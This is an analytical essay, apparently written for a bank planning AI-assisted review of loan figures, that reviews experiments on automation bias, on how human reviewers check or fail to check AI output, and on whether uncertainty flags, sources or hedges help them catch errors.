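The doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled as highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The researchers' correct answer was 50 for both. In a second experiment with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero. The doctors still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the highly sensitive group and 47.2 for the other.

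The labels affected both what evidence the doctors collected and how they interpreted it. In the first experiment, a typical doctor left only about three of the 30 highly sensitive patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients do without the drug. She could compare recoveries among the patients she treated, about 27 in the highly sensitive group and 17 in the other. But with groups that small, chance would make the two recovery rates differ by 14 points or more about a third of the time. The doctors had some evidence against the labels, but it was weaker than the researchers' account suggests.

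The second experiment by Vinas and colleagues also mixes two mistakes, following the AI's label and overrating a useless drug. The doctors overrated the drug even for patients whom the AI had labelled as barely sensitive, as people often do when most patients recover anyway. Only the 20-point difference between the groups clearly comes from the label. Vinas and colleagues also accept that deferring to an unfamiliar system could be sensible when a doctor knows nothing about the disease. Doctors who thought the AI more reliable did not follow its labels more closely, and neither attitude measure predicted whom they treated. In Beck's annotation experiment, by contrast, people with favourable views of AI missed more errors.

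### Rejecting correct advice

Reviewers also reject correct AI output, and in some experiments this causes more errors than accepting wrong output. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they abandoned their correct answer in 17 of 48 decisions (35%). When they were wrong and CORA was right, they failed to adopt its answer in 61 of 171 decisions (36%). The second mistake happened more than three times as often, despite the similar rates, because CORA was usually right. Overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

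Simply giving doctors a good system may not help them. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access should have done much better if they had generally deferred to it.

The largest study of radiologists found a similar result and explains it more fully. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, working paper revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI's probabilities for each disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They compared the radiologists' assessments with the combined judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

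The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' average performance, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though the radiologists moved their own probabilities towards them. Their performance improved when the AI's predictions were very confident and worsened when they were uncertain, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

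Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own information, which the researchers call automation neglect. This error alone cannot make anyone less accurate, because even a small adjustment towards useful information helps a little. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image.

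Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before an X-ray, and a shadow on the X-ray raises that to 67%, or 2-to-1 odds. The AI also gives 2-to-1 odds because it detected the same shadow, so the correct probability is still 67%. A radiologist who treats the two readings as independent evidence multiplies the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A reviewer can make the same mistake with two AI systems that read the same page, or with a colleague who has already seen the AI's answer.

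The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the information properly, most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. That conclusion depends on the AI tested, a 2019 image classifier that had no access to the patient's history. In review processes more broadly, seeing the AI's output can make a competent reviewer perform worse even when she does not trust it too much on average.

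### Does better AI make reviewers less careful?

If a system is nearly always right, a reviewer gains little by checking it. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, builds a model of this problem for a recruiter who must decide whether to call a candidate for interview. The AI gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1. The recruiter can either follow it or read the résumé properly, which costs her effort C but guarantees the right decision. A right decision is worth 1 to her. If a share p of candidates are good, the chance that a candidate with score s is good is

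P(good) = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

where a is the AI's precision. At a = 1 the score is worthless, and as a rises the AI's predictions become more accurate. The recruiter reads the résumé only when P(good) lies between C and 1 − C, because outside that range the chance that the AI is wrong is too small to justify the effort. If half the candidates are good and C is 0.1, the formulas give these results:

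| AI's accuracy alone | Résumés left unread | AI errors caught | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (a = 2) | 20% | 96% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% (a = 3) | 59% | 88% | 1.6% |
| 97% (a = 5) | 90% | 79% | 0.7% |

Improving the AI from 75% to 87.5% accuracy makes the final decisions worse, because the recruiter reads fewer résumés. A further improvement makes them better again, because the AI then makes so few errors that her inattention matters less. Her catch rate falls with both improvements. A bank whose reviewers' catch rate drops after an AI upgrade should therefore estimate how many errors get through in total before deciding that the upgrade was a mistake.

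Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the model simplifies by assuming a recruiter who reads the résumé is always right. This assumption makes the danger look greater than it is, because it means no AI could improve on her unaided accuracy. If careful reading still leaves some mistakes, a sufficiently good AI can be more accurate, and the temporary fall in accuracy may be necessary for a later gain.

He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, each of whom reviewed 44 résumés for a software job. The résumés used data on real people whose mathematical skills had been tested, so he could score the recruiters' choices against the test results. He randomly gave recruiters a perfect AI, a good AI, a poorer AI or none, and told them which they had. Recruiters with better AI spent less time on each résumé, were more likely to select the AI's candidate automatically, and were less accurate than recruiters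 with the poorer AI.

The drop in effort fits the theory well, but carelessness can't explain mistakes with the perfect AI, because a recruiter who followed it without looking would always have been right. At least part of the poor performance with very good AI was therefore under-reliance. Experienced recruiters drove the results. Their independent judgement improved on the poorer AI's recommendations but led to mistakes when the AI was perfect, and with better AI they did worse than inexperienced recruiters. The experiment supports the claim that better AI reduces checking, but it does not show that a bank should deliberately buy a worse system, especially if it could get the same attention by having reviewers check a sample of figures thoroughly.

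### Why the rates differ so much

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Some of the variation comes from the choice of denominator, as with the negative consultations that Rosbach and colleagues counted. Physicians in Chanda's study switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one 17 times. That is 35% of the decisions in which such a switch was possible, but 2.3% of all 736 decisions.

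The very low rates in some medical trials need to be interpreted with the same care. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with help from a working AI. With the AI, 9.1% of diagnoses changed from wrong to right and 0.6% from right to wrong. Only 12 diagnoses, or 0.2%, met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. These results are good evidence that the system helped overall, but the percentages are shares of all diagnoses, not just those where the AI was wrong. The harm count also excludes cases where a pathologist was already wrong without the AI and its wrong answer confirmed the mistake. About 8% of the diagnoses appear to have been wrong both with and without the AI, and some of these may be such cases.

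Difficulty matters because a reviewer who can't find the answer herself has little reason to overrule the AI. The junior breast-imaging residents put cancer cases in the correct BI-RADS group only 44% of the time even with a sensible risk estimate, and 16% of the time with a wrong one. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues note that radiologists are more likely to notice an algorithm's mistake when the signs in the image are clear. But an easy task does not guarantee a good review. The Greek teachers failed to correct marks that they could have recalculated in seconds.

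The share of wrong outputs also differs widely. It was 12.5% for CORA's own errors, 30% in Dratsch's experiment, 50% in the breast-imaging study, and 100% for the teachers, who each saw one mark. Accuracy fell more among Dratsch's radiologists than among the residents, even though fewer of the radiologists' suggestions were wrong. The tasks and participants differed too much for this comparison to show the effect of error rates, and only Dell'Acqua's experiment varied the error rate while keeping everything else the same. The seeded rates are all far above the 2% that the bank's reviewer faces, so results at those rates probably don't predict her catch rate well.

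Whether reviewers answer before seeing the AI's recommendation may explain some of the remaining variation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians and laypeople deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. In a study that Dusunceli Atman and colleagues cite, ten residents read mammograms alone and then with an AI, and changed their BI-RADS category in only 9.7% of readings. Reviewers who have already reached an answer can compare it with the AI's, and may not want to give it up. That also makes good advice easier to reject, so a low rate of changed answers isn't necessarily a success. Chanda's physicians all answered first, and they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI wrongly disagreed.

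## Do reviewers open a second source, and does it reveal the error?

To catch a wrong debt figure by checking it, the bank's reviewer has to open the annual report, notice that it contradicts the form, and act on the conflict by correcting, rejecting or escalating the figure. Suppose that reviewers open the report for 40% of wrong figures, notice the conflict in 70% of those cases, and act in 90% of the cases where they notice it. By checking, they catch

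0.40 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.252

or about 25% of the errors. They may also reject some odd-looking figures without opening anything. If they catch 10% of the wrong figures that they don't look up, that adds 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, for a total catch rate of about 31%.

These percentages are invented, but the calculation helps find the step that limits a review. If reviewers opened the report for 80% of wrong figures instead of 40%, the catch rate would rise to 52%. Noticing every conflict in the reports they already open would raise it to 42%, and acting on every conflict they notice would raise it to only 34%. Opening every report would still leave the catch rate at 63%, and it might be lower in practice because someone who opens a report only to satisfy a rule may read it less carefully.

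The bank also has to measure these rates on wrong figures alone. If reviewers open 40% of all reports, they may open a higher share when the figure is wrong, because some wrong figures look suspicious, or a lower share, because the AI's errors look especially plausible.

Few experiments record every step. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of people using AI advice and found that nearly all measured whether people relied on the answer, but far fewer measured whether they doubted or checked it. The evidence on each step therefore comes from different tasks, and multiplying the results together would not give a realistic catch rate for any one review.

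### Who opens the source?

In surveys, many people say they don't check AI output. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on language models' outputs without verifying them. They also cite an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI-generated content. These figures cover both trivial and serious uses, but professionals skip checks in serious work too. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents with legal citations made up by AI. Looking up the cases would have exposed the fake citations.

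Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to log the web addresses people visited instead of relying on participants' accounts of what they opened. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer and links to its sources. The answer was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. Participants could message the chatbot, press a button that opened Google's results, or use any other website or AI tool.

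On any one question, 36% to 38% of participants opened no other source. Most participants opened an ordinary web page, meaning one that was not an AI tool, either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63). The other 54 did so for some questions. Participants were no more likely to open a web page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Wrong answers got checked mainly because some people checked everything. An uncertainty flag is one attempt to direct checking to the answers that need it.

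People who trusted chatbots were much less likely to open web pages. Yazan and colleagues treat prior trust as a main driver of checking, but they measured it after the task. By then, someone who had checked three answers and found them wrong had good reason to report less trust. Participants' ratings of how hard each question was for the chatbot also predicted web searches, but participants gave these ratings after answering, when a search might already have turned up a conflict with the chatbot's answer.

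The opening rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The page had a search button under every answer, and the sample included only people willing to install a tracker, a minority of those who began the survey. The researchers also removed anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes, which excluded some of the clearest cases of accepting answers without checking. However, a few participants may have searched in another window to avoid the tracker, which would make the logged rates too low.

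### Did opening more pages help?

When the chatbot was wrong, the number of web pages participants opened did not significantly predict whether they accepted its answer or found the right one. The number of AI sources they consulted, such as other chatbots and AI search summaries, did not predict either outcome. Yet Yazan and colleagues report that consulting other AI sources predicts higher accuracy, and suggest doing so as an alternative to web search.

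The result combines all the questions, but the effect was significant only for those the chatbot answered correctly. A second AI that agreed with the chatbot may have stopped people from rejecting correct answers, which is useful but different from catching errors.

The result also reflects differences between people. Participants who generally used more AI sources were more accurate, but a given participant was no more accurate on the questions where she used more of them than usual. If a second AI were exposing errors, she should have done better on those questions. Perhaps people who habitually compare AI tools are better at this kind of task. But most participants opened no AI sources, so the comparison within each person is based on little data.

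The number of pages opened is also a weak measure of how well someone searched. A participant who finds a clear contradiction on the first page can stop there, while a confused one may open five more. Knowledge seemed to matter more than the number of pages. Participants who said they understood terms related to AI and chatbots did not check more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. They may have been better at judging what they found, which would help them notice a conflict.

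### Looking without noticing

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) shows the second step more clearly. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within range. When something broke, a red alarm came on and an automated aid named the cause, such as a blocked valve or a faulty sensor. The students then had to send a repair order. To check the diagnosis, they could click on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph to see its reading for ten seconds, so the computer logged every reading they opened.

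The researchers had identified the readings needed to confirm or refute each diagnosis. Diagnosing most faults took two to four readings, and the most complex also required the student to adjust the system and watch what happened. Throughout, she had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

In the first experiment, 42 students worked with an aid and 14 without. All had spent a long session learning to diagnose the faults themselves. The researchers told the students with the aid that it was highly reliable but imperfect and that they should check each diagnosis. In the main experiment, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 without it identified the same fault correctly, so the fault was not too hard for people with this training.

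Failing to check explains less than half of these errors. Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it. If all 24 students who caught the error had also opened every reading, then 24 of 35 complete checks, or 69%, caught the error. The share would be lower if some of those 24 caught it after an incomplete check.

Time spent on each reading distinguished students who caught the error from those who missed it better than the number of readings did. Those who caught it spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. The students who missed it seem to have checked the readings as a routine, much like Bainbridge's plant operators who wrote numbers in a log without taking them in.

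Manzey and colleagues tested this explanation on another 88 students. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the student had checked and what it had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much lower. The fifth student reported the contradictory readings correctly but had followed the aid anyway, and could give no clear reason.

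Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey evidently describe the same experiment in *Misuse of automation*, and call the pattern a "looking-but-not-seeing effect". The evidence for it is suggestive but rests on four people. Their memories may have changed after the decision, as with the pilots in Mosier's study who remembered cues that had never appeared. A student could have seen the low flow, dismissed it, then recalled a normal reading that fitted her choice. Still, of the 77 students who caught the error, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked, so poor memory for the readings was unusual.

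Far fewer students accepted the wrong diagnosis in this experiment than in the first, partly because half of them had already seen the aid fail once. In earlier experiments with the same simulation, the share who accepted it ranged from 21% to 75%. Physicians show the same general pattern. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, a study of physicians assessing AI advice, traces many wrong diagnoses to superficial searches for information and to decisions based on beliefs instead of data.

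A log showing that the bank's reviewer opened the annual report is therefore only modest evidence that she checked the figure. If opening a source counted as checking it, 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment would have done a complete check.

### A drug reference one click away

Medical prescribing is closer to the bank's task, because the reviewer compares a proposed decision with a written reference. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of medicines contained exactly one clear prescribing error, such as a drug that interacted badly with another on the list.

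For three patients, the software gave no alerts. For another three, it correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, it failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. Students could open the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard reference, from the prescribing screen or directly from an alert. The researchers told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the handbook and follow it if it disagreed with an alert.

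| Alerts | Missed the dangerous medicine | Withheld the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students had a good reference available and no automation to influence them, but they still missed about half of the errors. The handbook lists a drug's risks, but the student has to connect them with the patient's kidney function, allergies or other medicines. The bank's reviewer has an easier task than the students when she looks up a debt figure, but a similar one when she has to decide whether a guarantee in a footnote affects the loan.

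The wrong alerts produced both kinds of automation error. Students missed more dangerous medicines when the software failed to warn them than when they knew it wasn't checking, and they withheld most of the safe medicines that it warned against. But the missing warning and the false warning always came together. A student who had dealt with the false warning may have thought she had found the problem and stopped looking, so the missing warning alone may not explain the whole rise from 49% to 78%.

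The alerts could still be worth having. If they work correctly for a share q of patients and fail in this way for the rest, students miss 8.3q + 77.8(1 − q) per cent of the dangerous medicines, which is below 49.1% when q is above about 41%. A hospital with reasonably good software would therefore prevent more of these errors by keeping the alerts, but it would also have to count the safe and necessary medicines that patients don't get because of false warnings.

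In a later paper, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) looked at whether medical students opened references at all. They found that students checked prescriptions less when the software supplied alerts. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary of the same title, this happened even when the alerts were wrong. Lyell and colleagues found that, when alerts were wrong, less checking was associated with more prescribing errors. This fits the idea that alerts replace people's own searches. The link is only a correlation, however, and students who know less about medicines may both look up the wrong things and make more mistakes.

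### Seeing the conflict and accepting anyway

Reviewers sometimes see a conflict and still let the error through. In the 2017 experiment, students overrode correct alerts for 8.3% of patients, even though the alert described the danger. They often explained that the patient needed the drug for a particular condition or already took it regularly. Other students overrode false alerts because they found no such interaction in the handbook and trusted the handbook over the software.

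The breast-imaging residents described earlier also failed at this last step when they put a patient in the correct category but then chose the management that the AI's wrong estimate implied. In the spacecraft simulation, only one student in the second experiment clearly failed there, possibly because the simulation left less room for judgement. Its gauges plainly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, and the student had learned exactly what each reading meant. A doctor, however, can nearly always think of a reason why a general warning might not apply to a particular patient.

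A chatbot's tone may affect which source people believe when sources conflict. Yazan and colleagues gave about half their participants a version that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional language. These participants agreed with its wrong answers more often than those who had the neutral version, though they checked other sources about as much. Yazan and colleagues think warmth made people more likely to side with the chatbot when they were uncertain. This is plausible, but the researchers did not record what participants read on other sites, so nobody knows how many had seen a conflict. Warmth had no significant effect on how often participants got the right answer.

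### Is the check worth the effort?

People may skip a check because they judge, more or less consciously, that the likely gain isn't worth the effort, as in the earlier calculation for the bank's reviewer. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) developed a similar cost-benefit account for AI advice and studied it with people solving mazes alongside a simulated AI. In their account, over-reliance is a choice that responds to effort and reward, so an organisation could reduce it by making checks easier or by making errors have worse consequences for the reviewer.

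The spacecraft experiments offer some support. While the aid was working correctly, students carried out 97.6% of the necessary steps for faults that needed two readings, 93.1% for those that needed three or four, and 91.1% for those that also required adjusting the system. Students whose aid carried out the repair for them skipped the most steps on the hardest checks, usually opening the readings but not making the adjustments. Over time, students also stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but still opened nearly all the essential ones, as someone trying to save effort without losing accuracy would.

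Some people also say their trust depends on the stakes. One of Ryser's 192 survey participants wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put their trust at 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Only 11% of participants described adjusting their trust to the situation, and the study did not observe what participants checked.

The account explains Skitka's students less well, because they missed events on gauges that were on the same screen and took only a glance to read. Their joystick task may have made even a glance hard to spare. Yazan's participants are harder to explain, because most of them followed a fixed habit across six questions on unrelated subjects. Perhaps they weighed the effort once, decided whether chatbots were worth checking, and stuck to that. If so, making one particular check easier might not change much. Effort alone also can't explain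 why some students in the simulation put in the full effort c of a check and gained nothing from it. Their inattention had reduced d to zero.

To test whether sources help people check an AI's answers, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave people wrong answers to factual questions, with or without explanations and sources. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or contained a noticeable inconsistency. Explanations alone could make people rely more on an answer, whether it was right or wrong. People who received explanations also rated the responses more highly and asked fewer follow-up questions. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while explanations may only make it feel complete.

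A reviewer can spot an inconsistency, by contrast, without opening a second source. If the bank's form gives total debt as 41.8 million but lists individual loans that add up to 56.3 million, she can tell with almost no effort that one of the numbers must be wrong. But this only helps with errors that make the form inconsistent. If an AI copied every number from last year's column, the form would still add up.

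The benefit of sources is less certain, because people may respond to a citation without opening it. The chatbot in Yazan's experiment was instructed to always give links, yet the pages it linked to made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. Ryser and colleagues cite research in which people tended to trust answers with references, even when the references were invented or irrelevant, and lost trust once they checked them. A citation can therefore make a wrong answer more convincing to a reviewer who doesn't open it.

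### When the second source repeats the mistake

A second source helps only if it is likely to be right when the AI is wrong. The spacecraft simulation and the prescribing experiment were both designed to provide such a source. In the simulation, the gauges always contradicted the wrong diagnosis. In the prescribing experiment, the handbook was a respected reference independent of the alerts. Reviewers outside the laboratory often have to use sources that share the AI's errors.

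In Yazan's experiment, the researchers used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer to each question, so a second source could repeat the error. When the chatbot named Venezuela as second to Brazil in plant biodiversity, the correct answer was Colombia, but participants could find a Wikipedia entry that also ranked Venezuela higher. When it gave 2000 as the year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, they could find pages about an Estonian law passed that year. The researchers' answer was 2009, in France, because they did not think the Estonian law framed access as a basic human right. Participants did worst on this question, and a reader could reasonably dispute the researchers' answer.

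Many participants said they trusted an answer when several sources agreed. That is sensible if the sources are independent, but here the web pages and the chatbot could easily be repeating the same mistake. This may be the main reason opening more web pages did not help. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

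Using a second AI raises the same problem, and its agreement can be worth very little. Suppose that the bank's AI gets 2% of figures wrong, and that a second system agrees with 95% of the figures the first gets right. Let r be the share of the first system's errors that the second repeats. When both systems agree on a figure, the chance that it is wrong is

0.02r / (0.02r + 0.98 × 0.95)

If the second system repeats 5% of the errors, that chance is about 0.1%, down from 2%. If it repeats 60% of them, perhaps because both systems misread tables with two years side by side, the chance is 1.3%. The reviewer would see the same agreement in both cases. To find out which case applies, the bank has to run the second system on figures it knows the first got wrong.

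Asking the same AI again can help with some errors. In Yazan's experiment, participants were slightly more accurate on questions where they sent the chatbot more messages than usual. But the researchers had generated several answers to each question to obtain both a right and a wrong one, so the chatbot may sometimes have given the right answer when asked again. Asking again would not reveal an error that a system makes every time, such as misreading a table in the same way.

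The AI can also undermine a good source by choosing which part of it the reviewer sees. Suppose the bank's form displays a small image of the table cell from which the system took the debt figure. The reviewer sees 41.8 million on both the form and the image, and she accepts it. The image is a genuine piece of the annual report, but it leaves out the column heading that shows the figure is from last year. Checking the image takes only two seconds, but it can't reveal this type of error.

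The whole table with its headings would take the reviewer slightly longer to read, but it would reveal that the year is wrong. Showing the table would not reveal the missing guarantee, because the system never found the footnote and has no excerpt from it to show. A summary by the same system would probably omit the guarantee too.

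## Do uncertainty flags make reviewers check?

Without prompting, people often check wrong outputs no more than right ones, as Yazan's participants did with the chatbot's answers. An uncertainty flag could direct their checking better, but only if it tends to appear on wrong outputs and reviewers respond by opening the source.

### How a system produces a flag

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software can turn these probabilities into flags. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, averaged the log probabilities of the tokens that made up each word and calculated

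uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

Suppose the bank's system writes the debt figure, 41.8, as two tokens, "41" with a probability of 0.90 and ".8" with a probability of 0.40. The formula gives an average probability of 0.60, so the figure's uncertainty is 40%. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) used a simpler rule in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. For numbers above 1, they looked only at the part before the decimal point and coloured the number red if that token's probability was 50% or less. Their rule would not colour 41.8 red, however low the probability of ".8".

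Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) warn in *I'm Not Sure, But* that these probabilities may not match what users mean by uncertainty. A model may divide probability between "debt" and "borrowings" when either word would do, and it may copy last year's figure of 41.8 million by mistake with a probability of 0.99.

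Another method is to prompt the model for a confidence rating, as a percentage or a phrase. A third is to run the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If nine of ten runs give 41.8 million, that figure gets a score of 90%. But repeated runs can't expose an error the system makes every time.

None of these methods flags an error made with high confidence, so calibration matters. Kim and colleagues cite several studies that found language models were overconfident and their hedging phrases matched their accuracy poorly. Those studies tested models from 2023 or before. Villavicencio and colleagues, citing a 2025 survey, still describe the methods as often overconfident when the answer is wrong.

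However, a well-calibrated system may not help a reviewer choose which figures to check. If 2% of the bank's figures are wrong and the system marks every figure as 98% certain, it is perfectly calibrated, but she can't choose by score because every score is the same. A badly calibrated system could be more useful. If it gave right figures 99.9% and wrong ones 99%, it would be far too confident about the wrong ones, but flagging every figure below 99.5% would catch them all. The bank needs scores that separate wrong figures from right ones, and a threshold set from its own records.

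### Flags on words, reasoning steps and whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues tested three kinds of flag on 192 people in the United States, none of whom worked in medicine. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether the US drug regulator has approved spironolactone for treating acne (it hasn't). Every question came with an answer that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance, along with links to sources. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could also search Google from a panel on the same screen, and the software logged their link clicks and searches.

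The researchers divided people into four groups of 48, who all saw the same answers. One group saw no flags, and another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. The third group saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The model itself stated the scores for both of these groups, though the researchers adjusted those in the diagram. The last group saw words shaded red according to their token probabilities, and could set how uncertain a word had to be before it was shaded.

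The published rates of agreement with the AI give these results:

| Flag shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 17% | 66% |
| Score for the whole answer | 45% | 23% | 62% |
| Scores on reasoning steps | 48% | 18% | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 43% | 11% | 65% |

None of the flags significantly changed accuracy. A coin toss would reject half of the wrong answers, and no group did better than that.

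Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The table suggests that people with highlights rejected fewer answers, both correct and false, as if their threshold for rejecting had gone up. Villavicencio and colleagues think that marking individual words reassures people about the unmarked words. That seems plausible, because most words in fluent text are predictable, so a false answer can have only a few words marked in red. But the effect is small and the researchers compared the groups on many outcomes, so the finding should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

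People who saw scores on reasoning steps did less outside checking. They searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% in the group without flags, and their logged rate of link clicks was 31.8%, compared with 55.7%. Twelve of the 48 said afterwards that they had not verified the answers, compared with five in the whole-answer group and four in the highlighted-word group. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check. The diagram also presented the argument in a new form, so the scores may not be the reason people checked less.

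Searches may not have fallen on the wrong answers, where they mattered most. People who saw the diagram searched on 33.9% of the wrong answers, almost exactly the overall rate in the group without flags, but on only 15.7% of the right ones. In the group without flags, checking did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The diagram may therefore have saved people some unnecessary searches. The link clicks are harder to interpret, because the reported rates for the diagram group, 20.4% for wrong answers and 11.8% for right ones, can't average to 31.8%. The diagram group rejected as many wrong answers as the group without flags, so the additional checking in the group without flags seems to have achieved very little.

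Villavicencio and colleagues offer two reasons why accuracy did not improve: the scores were overconfident and the questions were hard. The first reason fits the whole-answer scores poorly. The four wrong answers had uncertainty scores of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while the right answers included scores of 52%, 21% and 7%. Rejecting every answer with a score above 50% would have caught three of the four wrong answers, but the people who saw these scores caught fewer than half.

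Taken literally, an uncertainty of 87% on a yes-or-no question means the opposite answer is probably right. Few people seem to have read it that way. One person wrote, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined", and others noticed that the scores didn't always match the quality of the answers. Eight questions are far too few to judge the model's calibration, but they do show that people can fail to use a score that would have helped them.

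### Why some earlier experiments found a benefit

Kim and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2023 with 404 people and eight medical questions, using real answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them wrong. For some participants, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

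Accuracy over all eight questions was 63.9% without hedges and 72.8% with first-person hedges. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. When the AI's answer was wrong, people in the first-person group answered correctly 52.0% of the time if it had a hedge and 43.6% if it did not. When the AI's answer was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%.

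These hedges carried no information, so they can only have made people more sceptical in general. That helped because half of the answers were wrong. At the bank's error rate of 2%, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by nearly 3 percentage points, although people would catch more errors. Another group in the experiment, which saw no AI answers, was right on 64.7% of the questions that the AI got wrong, so the hedges undid only part of the harm from seeing a wrong answer.

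It is less clear that the hedges made people check. Participants in the first-person group said they had searched the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones, but the logged rate of link clicks was no higher for hedged answers. People's accounts of their checking were unreliable. They said they had used the linked sources for roughly two thirds to 70% of questions, but they clicked a link for only about a third. One participant said they had read the link's title and taken that as confirmation.

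The wording of a hedge strongly affects whether people say they will rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an experiment on trivia questions, reports that people chose to use a model's answer instead of looking it up themselves for 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's". Every percentage in its list is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 choices per phrase, but the range is too wide to be chance. A system that puts "I am certain" before a wrong figure does more harm than one that gives the figure alone.

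Spatharioti and colleagues found the largest benefit from uncertainty flags. They asked 120 people to compare pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length, using an AI search tool built on GPT-3. The tool was reliable for the first two pairs. For the third pair, its first response usually contained a wrong measurement, which was marked in red for two of the three groups. For this pair, 26% of people who saw no colours chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw low-confidence numbers marked in red and 58% of those who also saw high-confidence numbers marked in green.

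The logs show that the red marks prompted checks, mostly when a check was needed. Among people who saw the colours and began by asking for the full comparison, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question about the second pair, where the response was right, and 15 of 31 did so for the third, where it was wrong. Among people without colours who began the same way, only 2 of 19 followed up on either pair.

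Spatharioti's experiment gave flags unusually favourable conditions. The researchers chose an error on which the model's confidence was low, so the red flag appeared on the incorrect figure. They also gave the tool the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the third pair, so anyone who asked again got correct information. Real systems often repeat a mistake when asked again. In Villavicencio's experiment, checking meant reading medical pages and working out how they applied, and many people who did this still got the answer wrong. Even with a red number on the screen and an easy way to correct it, more than four in ten of Spatharioti's participants chose the wrong car.

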